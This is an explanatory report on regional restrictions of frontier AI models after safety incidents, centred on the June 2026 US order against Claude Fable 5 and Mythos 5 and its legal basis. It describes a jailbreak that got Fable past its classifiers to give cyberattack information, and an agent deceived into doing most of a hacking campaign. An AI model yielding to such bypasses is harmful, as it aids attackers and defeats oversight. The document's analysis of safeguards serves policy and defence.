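# Conditional regional restrictions on access to frontier AI models after a safety incident

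## What a conditional regional restriction is

A conditional regional restriction limits access to a frontier AI model in response to a safety incident. It applies only to some places or nationalities and ends once stated conditions are met. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. A safety incident is an event showing that a model has caused harm, escaped its limits or lost a safeguard, or could readily do so. Governments can impose such a restriction by law, and developers can impose one by choosing which customers to serve.

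A restriction counts as "regional" if location, or a proxy for it, determines who loses access to the model. The restriction can follow a national border, but it can also depend on a user's citizenship or the country where a company has its headquarters. In those cases, it may apply to one person while a colleague in the same office keeps full access.

### What can be cut off

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds to a user's input, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openness in AI, explains. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models private, while other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These are often called "open source", but that usually overstates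 their openness, because developers seldom release the training data and training process as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can later publish a closed model's weights but cannot recall them once they are published.

A developer that keeps its weights private sells hosted access instead. Customers use the model over the internet, through a chat window or their own software, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider keeps a good deal of control after release. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can monitor usage, limit how fast a customer sends requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards,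 revoke an account, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A provider restricts a hosted model by refusing requests, and it can start within hours if it can tell whose requests to refuse. Restricting weights only works on people who do not have the file yet.

Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train or run a model. A foreign customer can buy chips or rent time on someone else's. US lawyers call the second arrangement remote access, which *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The owner of rented chips can end the rental, but a manufacturer that has already shipped chips has far fewer options, mainly the terms of the sale and whatever the law lets it or its government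 enforce abroad. Restricting compute is also an indirect way to restrict access to a particular model. Taking chips away from a country makes it harder to train or run any model there, including models that had nothing to do with the incident, and doesn't stop people there from using a model hosted elsewhere.

### Jailbreaks and classifiers

The reported incident behind the June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user seeking instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak can be as simple as a false story about why the user wants the answer, and need not involve any technical intrusion.

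A safety classifier, one of the safeguards a jailbreaker has to beat, is a smaller AI system that monitors an exchange and steps in when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers pass such requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this covers certain requests about cyber operations, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities into a rival. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. A regional restriction therefore need not cut foreign customers off, because a host can give them a more heavily guarded version that runs on the same weights.

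Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the classifier still yields only harmless content. The company calls such a jailbreak minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has an interest in drawing these distinctions, since it was arguing that the June finding was minor, but anyone writing a rule needs some such scale. The company also says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule triggered by any jailbreak would apply to every frontier model.

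### The four parts

A conditional regional restriction has a trigger, a line, a measure and an exit condition. The trigger is the event or finding that starts it. The line determines who is restricted. The measure is what they lose, which may be the weights, hosted access, compute or some part of these. The exit condition is what someone must show or do before access returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "if-then commitments" for rules of the form "if this happens, we do that". A conditional regional restriction is an if-then commitment that also specifies where it applies and what would end it.

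In a hypothetical case, a company called Northgate, based in country A, hosts a model called Heron and serves customers in sixty countries. A university team shows A's regulator a prompt that makes Heron write working attack code for the controllers that run water pumps. The prompt works in seven out of ten tries. The regulator's published rules list repeatable bypasses involving such targets as grounds for action, so the demonstration is the trigger. The regulator draws the boundary around A and five partner countries whose police have agreed to trace and prosecute misuse. Under the measure, Northgate refuses requests to Heron from customers in the other fifty-four countries but continues to serve them an older, weaker model. Northgate then trains a new classifier. The exit condition is a test in which a government laboratory tries the original prompt and 500 variations on it. If fewer than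 five get through, access returns everywhere the next day.

Even in this simple example, the rule is over-inclusive because it restricts people who pose no risk. A hospital in one of the fifty-four countries loses Heron although nobody there has ever tried to attack a water pump. The rule is also under-inclusive, because a criminal in A keeps Heron, as does one abroad who uses a stolen account from A. If the regulator had left out the laboratory test, the restriction would last until officials felt comfortable, and Northgate would not know what to fix. If Northgate had published Heron's weights in the spring, the order could still stop Northgate's own service, but copies of Heron in the fifty-four countries would keep working.

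Real restrictions can leave some parts undefined. Three days after the June order, Hoefer (2026) observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the United States already had a government body testing frontier models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. The order therefore had a line and a measure, but its trigger had no public definition.

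### What it is not

Several related measures lack one of the four parts. A standing embargo has a line and a measure but no incident. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Controls of this kind apply to a Chinese company because of where it is headquartered, regardless of any recent incident involving a model.

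In a global recall, the developer withdraws the model from everyone. The June order is hard to classify because it was legally a regional restriction but had the effect of a recall for users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. It covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it could not reliably check nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to "recalling" a model.

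A pause in training is less like a conditional regional restriction, because the developer stops making its next model but customers keep the one they have. An employer's ban on a tool applies only to its own staff. If a bank forbids its analysts to use Heron at work, Northgate still provides it to them at home.

### Supplier side and receiver side

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which is everyone else to varying degrees. This suggests two kinds of restriction. In a supplier-side restriction, the producing state or company stops access abroad, as A's regulator did with Heron. In a receiver-side restriction, a state keeps a model off its own market. For example, country B, one of A's five partners, might see the same demonstration and order Northgate to stop serving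 people in B. B can fine Northgate's local office or tell internet companies in B to block the service, but it has no control over servers in A.

The two kinds of restriction suit different harms. If a model gives B's citizens dangerous medical advice, B can prevent much of the harm by blocking the model at home. Blocking it protects B much less against attack code, because someone in a third country can use Heron to write the code and aim it at B's water pumps. Only A or Northgate can refuse that person's requests. But a supplier-side restriction takes the model away from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, and it leaves the decision with a government that those defenders did not elect.

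### The American legal terms

The June order rested on US export control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients. BIS applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes a rule listing which items need a licence for which destinations, and exporters then apply.

BIS can impose a restriction quickly by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that particular exports now need a licence, even if they needed none the day before. Venable (2024), a law firm, explains that the letter also sets out how BIS will judge applications, anywhere from case by case to a presumption of refusal, and that a company that goes ahead without authorisation breaks the regulations. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade publication, BIS sent such letters to chip companies in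 2022, before a public rule on chip exports to China that October. The letter of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic was another, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The speed is useful after an incident, but a licensing policy is a poor substitute for an exit condition because it gives an applicant some idea of its chances and may not specify what repair would end the requirement.

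A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in Texas, the law treats the file as having gone to India. The rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The concept helps explain how an export order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. There is a separate dispute over whether answering a prompt over the internet is an export at all. Hoefer notes that export control powers developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another.

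### Why the question became practical in 2026

Woodward and Rogoyski trace the change to two events seven months apart. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations by falsely presenting the work to the model as defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The June order then cut off businesses and governments in allied countries from two frontier models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that, between these events, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. None finished the whole attack, and most real break-ins still exploit basic security failings,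 so the danger is easy to overstate. Still, governments now had a reason to cut off access, though very few could do so because two countries held about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. How much a cut-off achieves depends partly on how soon the people it shuts out can get something similar elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between the best proprietary models and advanced open-weight ones at only several months.

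## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a licence. The restriction lasted eighteen days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The public record consists mainly of three letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two posts by Anthropic, and remarks by unnamed people on both sides, so much of it comes from only one side.

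### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models. Anthropic says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

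On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about jailbreaks of Anthropic's strongest models, according to Axios (2026). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon shared their report with the government. It is unclear who initiated the exchange. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon would not discuss it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

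An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned the company at 1pm Eastern time on Friday and told it to roll back both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. More calls followed, some between senior officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The source said Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm and users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm.

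### What the letter said

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the central clause, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individually validated licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

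Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this clause limits access by both territory and person. If using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, which lawyers dispute, the territorial limit covered an American citizen working from a hotel in Paris. The limit on persons covered a French engineer in Boston unless she was a permanent resident. Anthropic's statement uses the looser phrase "foreign national", and most press coverage followed it. The order applied to the company's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work.

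HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the fullest paraphrase of the letter, but it is a weak source that reposts a trade article. According to it, the letter also covered transfers of the models between or within foreign countries and specified the government website Anthropic had to apply through. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

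Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* notes that the letter mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Amazon's finding. According to Harvard Law Review, it also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. So the letter didn't tell Anthropic which incident had prompted the restriction or what the company would have to fix to end it. The letter said penalties would be prompt and both criminal and civil.

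Several accounts say that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Gizmodo mentions the deadline right after describing the letter, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes it to the letter. But the passages that Bloomberg, Reuters and Gizmodo quote don't include a deadline, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Only Anthropic's side has described the deadline. Axios' source said that the government gave the company ninety minutes to take the models down before imposing export controls, and a source familiar with Anthropic gave Nolan the same number. If the clock started with the 1pm call, it ran out at 2:30pm, nearly three hours before the letter came, and users kept Fable for more than four hours after the letter. The deadline therefore looks like an ultimatum given by phone.

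### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it blocked all users from both models because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available because the order did not cover them.

The company already prohibited use of its products from within China, a rule based on the customer's location. The June order also depended on the customer's nationality, which the company could not determine from an internet connection. Nationality is even harder to check for business customers, since dozens of employees may send requests through one account, and software may send them automatically.

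A worldwide shutdown was probably the only way to comply on that Friday evening. The claim that sorting users was infeasible comes from Anthropic, but senators repeated it without objection in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. In principle, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for firms that promised to let only citizens and permanent residents use it from inside the United States. That would have required contracts and a way to check compliance, and Anthropic had little reason to improvise them when it faced criminal penalties for a mistake.

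### Two accounts of the same Friday

Over the weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account, which Nolan reported. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Bessent had told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, though compliance was voluntary.

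On the night of the shutdown, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models' release. If officials made that request before 9 June, it is hard to reconcile with the approval that Anthropic's side says it received. If they made it on 12 June, the official may have been describing the 1pm call. The later date fits Sacks' account better, because he says the request followed the discovery of the jailbreak. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns, whether it had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether it had given the developer the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

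Anthropic's side says it did not get that chance. Its source told Axios that the company immediately tried to learn what the threat was so that it could remedy it, while the government kept repeating its demand. But Politico reports that Amodei argued during the calls that Amazon's bypass was narrow, so he must have learned the substance of the complaint before the calls ended. By the evening, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was behind the order. It says the government itself had offered only verbal evidence.

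In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the models down, and Anthropic did not do so until a legal order arrived. The accounts differ on whether the company knew enough to fix anything in the meantime. President Trump was kinder to the company than his officials were. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported on 19 June that he had told an interviewer the company had "behaved very responsibly" after the order.

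A more serious allegation, reported by Semafor from unnamed sources and relayed by Nolan, was that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor cautioned that it was unclear how officials had reached the suspicion or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If true, the report would be the strongest public link between the jailbreak and the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence, but it rests on only one outlet's sources. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for thirty days to investigate misuse, so there should have been some records to check the suspicion against.

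Officials also gave different reasons for the order, each implying a different condition for lifting it. Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the jailbreak so that Fable could return. The official who spoke to Axios on the first night said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A better classifier would satisfy Sacks but would not harden government networks, and hardening those networks would not keep a capable model from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate an end to the order without a consistent account of its purpose from officials.

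### What the bypass produced

On 12 June Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, all simple and already known. Its longer account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, described a more alarming method that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Whether the flaws were already known is a large part of the dispute, because anyone can look up a known flaw and careful organisations will often have fixed it, while nobody has had a chance to defend against an unknown one.

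Anthropic then ran the same problems through weaker models and reports that many of them found the vulnerabilities Fable had found. These included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it names succeeded on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Kimi's result is the most damaging to the case for the order, because anyone abroad who wanted this particular help could download the model, and no American licence requirement could take that copy back.

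Anthropic ran the tests itself, on its own product, during a dispute with its regulator. It did not report success rates or how much guidance each model received, which matters because finding a flaw is easier when someone has pointed the model to the right piece of code. More importantly, the tests compared outputs that Amazon's researchers had already obtained, so they could not show what a more patient or more skilled user might have got from Fable with the same trick.

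The administration's strongest argument is that Mythos 5 is more capable than other models. Anthropic says that it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep users from those abilities. Nolan relays an official's remark to Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they fell short of Mythos' capability. On this view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can match one result, because Amazon had shown that the safeguards could fail, and the next failure might expose an ability that no weaker model has.

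Anthropic denies that this failure exposed anything of the kind. It says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards block as a precaution, and that no tester had found a general way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. She also signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, which had more than forty signatures by the evening of 14 June and more than eighty in Reuters' later count. Her view carries more weight than that of most other signatories because she had read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her.

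The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the bypass produced. How far someone could have pushed it is still an open question, because Amazon has declined to discuss its work and the published passages of Lutnick's letters contain no test results. The government's procedure did not help answer that question. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told a House committee that the order went through no interagency review and that none was required. Commerce could therefore act on Amazon's finding without waiting for other departments to examine it.

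### The partial release of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the first weekend and met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on Monday 15 June. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei. Legion LegalTech, a California legal-software company that had used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

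Lutnick's second letter came on 26 June. Under its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The licence requirement for Fable 5 remained.

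Mythos came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. It had only ever gone to a small group of partners, so the government could look at each organisation by name, which it could not do with members of the public who used Fable.

The annex also removed the problem that had caused the shutdown. Access now depended on whether a person worked for a listed organisation, regardless of nationality. A Brazilian engineer at a listed power company could use Mythos without Anthropic or her employer checking her passport. Anthropic could therefore restore access without building the nationality check it had lacked two weeks earlier.

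The letter said little about why the government had relented. It credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were now in place for these partners. Axios wrote at the time that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

### What changed before the lifting

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic's 30 June post supplied most of the detail about what had changed.

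The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic, working with the government, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that specific technique in "over 99%" of cases. Some press reports give the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's post doesn't support that precision.

The difference matters when someone keeps trying. If one attempt in a hundred got through, and each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). At one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A block rate of "over 99%" therefore puts the chance somewhere below 63 per cent. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. An account that sends a hundred such requests may well also attract attention.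 The percentage covers only the technique that Amazon found, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable then notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens and says it will refine the classifier. Many users had already complained that Fable's original safeguards were too broad.

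Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic, not CAISI, reported that the researchers agreed both versions were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. It would also suggest that the new classifier only modestly improved safeguards that already worked fairly well.

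Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards so that others can test them.
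- It will create teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The government had already tested Fable before its release, and Anthropic says its list combines existing work with new proposals. The list offers early access for testing. Lutnick summarized the agreement differently, writing that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report any malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Working together on releases could mean only early access for testing, or it could give officials a say over when a model comes out. Lutnick encouraged the broader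 reading when he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The government had restricted access by citizenship and location, but it lifted the restriction after these changes, none of which depended on nationality. The classifier treats requests the same way whatever country they come from, and the commitments concern Anthropic's relations with the US government.

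### A restriction that nobody saw working

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own website and apps, with the large cloud platforms to follow. Lifting the controls did not by itself restore every foreign partner's access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more of its domestic and international Glasswing partners.

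Between 12 and 26 June, the order distinguished between foreign and American users, but no customer in either group had access to either model. TechSpot's coverage of Legion's lawsuit is almost certainly wrong about this. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with access controls based on nationality and that Legion's developers in Canada remained cut off, which would be the only known case of such controls operating on a frontier model. However, the letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable in place, Anthropic's spokesperson was still talking about making Fable available again at that point, and the company dates Fable's return to 1 July.

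Access to Mythos 5 came closest to a working regional restriction in the last days of June, when some US organisations had the model and Anthropic's international partners were waiting for it. But some domestic partners were also waiting, and foreign employees of the listed organisations had access, so access was not divided by nationality.

The case shows that a government can have a hosted model shut down about nine hours after the first telephone call. It does not show how many foreign users would have evaded a nationality check, or how many Americans the check would have wrongly blocked. The losses that foreign customers reported in the first two weeks are also hard to interpret, because their American competitors had lost the models too. If the restriction had worked as written, those competitors would have kept Fable 5, and the excluded customers might have been hurt more.

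## Who has the legal power to restrict access

No judge has ruled on whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the June order. Anthropic obeyed it without going to court. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. American power over hosted models therefore still depends on whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, which remains unsettled.

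### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her question goes to a data centre in Virginia, where the model runs, and a few paragraphs of text come back to her while the weights stay in Virginia.

The Export Administration Regulations define an export in two main ways. The first is sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". The second, called a deemed export, is a "release in the United States of 'technology' or source code to a foreign person", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals its technology or source code, or when someone passes that information on in speech or writing. The deemed-export definition covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

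To restrict access for the engineer in Lyon, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent a controlled item abroad. To restrict it for her French colleague in Boston, Commerce has to show that Anthropic released controlled technology to him. Whether it can show either depends on what the controlled item is. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

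The weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would restrict only the foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

The argument about content relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote a working attack tool for the engineer in Lyon, that text would certainly have left the country and might qualify as technology, though help with a spreadsheet would not. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. It also objects that the answers don't exist until someone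 asks for them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. At most, the argument seems to support a licence requirement for certain kinds of answers, roughly those that Fable's classifiers are already meant to block. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would also need the claim that those classifiers don't work, which was the point Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

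BIS's own past advice is the main obstacle to restricting access itself. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on when selling software over the internet. The reasoning, as WilmerHale quotes it, was that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable subscription meets those conditions, unless the model's answers count as controlled technology.

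### The case for stretching the definition

The government's defenders argue from the purpose of export controls. As Loveless describes their position in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. A foreign intelligence service has little need for the model file if it can get the same work out of the model through a subscription, so exempting hosted access would give the customer nearly everything the control was meant to withhold.

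A more technical argument is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival rebuild much of the model, then selling answers might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review replies that object code can also be reverse-engineered into source code, with a lot of effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though distillation may be easier than reverse engineering. Even if the argument works, it applies to customers who send enormous numbers of queries, not to the engineer in Lyon who asks one question.

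Commerce could also argue that advisory opinions are only an agency's reading of its own rules, which it may revise. BIS partly did so in its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that BIS now regards renting such chips to Chinese companies as forbidden since 2023, though many companies had thought it lawful. That should worry any AI developer relying on the old opinions. The November rule still gives the June order only limited support, because its licence requirement applies to physical chips and servers, which are plainly exportable. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule.

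The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle much of this by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, but it had not become law by November. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which makes it harder for the government to claim that it already had this power. This isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm an existing power, and courts are wary of reading much into a bill that hasn't become law.

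On the present wording, the argument that ordinary hosted use is not an export looks stronger. If a court accepted the government's view, the effects would go well beyond Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an American company could also face licensing requirements if its internal software sent requests to a controlled model on behalf of foreign employees.

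Sanctions law is another possible basis, since the Treasury Department already bars companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind those sanctions, exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this basis is even weaker than export control law, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

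### What an is-informed letter allows and lacks

Lutnick cited two powers. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries will get an item.

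The second power, section 744.22, concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. A letter limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend and closer to the location rule Anthropic already applied to China, and it might not have forced a global shutdown.

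BIS had mostly used such letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that earlier letters to chip exporters generally imposed licence requirements for dealings with specific Chinese counterparties. BIS keeps the letters private, which can be sensible when the government is watching a suspected front company and doesn't want to warn it. That reason is much weaker for a product with customers all over the world, who were bound to notice when it became unavailable.

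The secrecy also leaves other developers without criteria to check their own models against. In a June letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four signatories had to ask whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, what would lead it to rescind the requirement, how long that decision would take, and who would make it. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. The head of BIS later told a House committee that the order had needed no interagency review.

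Normally an agency that wants to regulate an industry publishes a draft rule, invites objections and answers them before the rule takes effect. This process, called notice and comment, is too slow for a real emergency. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list. Every developer would then know which capabilities concern the government. More generally, Hoefer argues that individual enforcement decisions become precedents, which can add up to a rulebook before anyone deliberately writes one.

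Challenging a letter is also hard. An exporter can ordinarily ask the Under Secretary who runs BIS to reconsider an administrative action, but Lutnick, the Under Secretary's superior, had signed this letter himself. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to ask federal courts to overturn an agency's action as unreasonable. That leaves narrower claims, mainly that the agency exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

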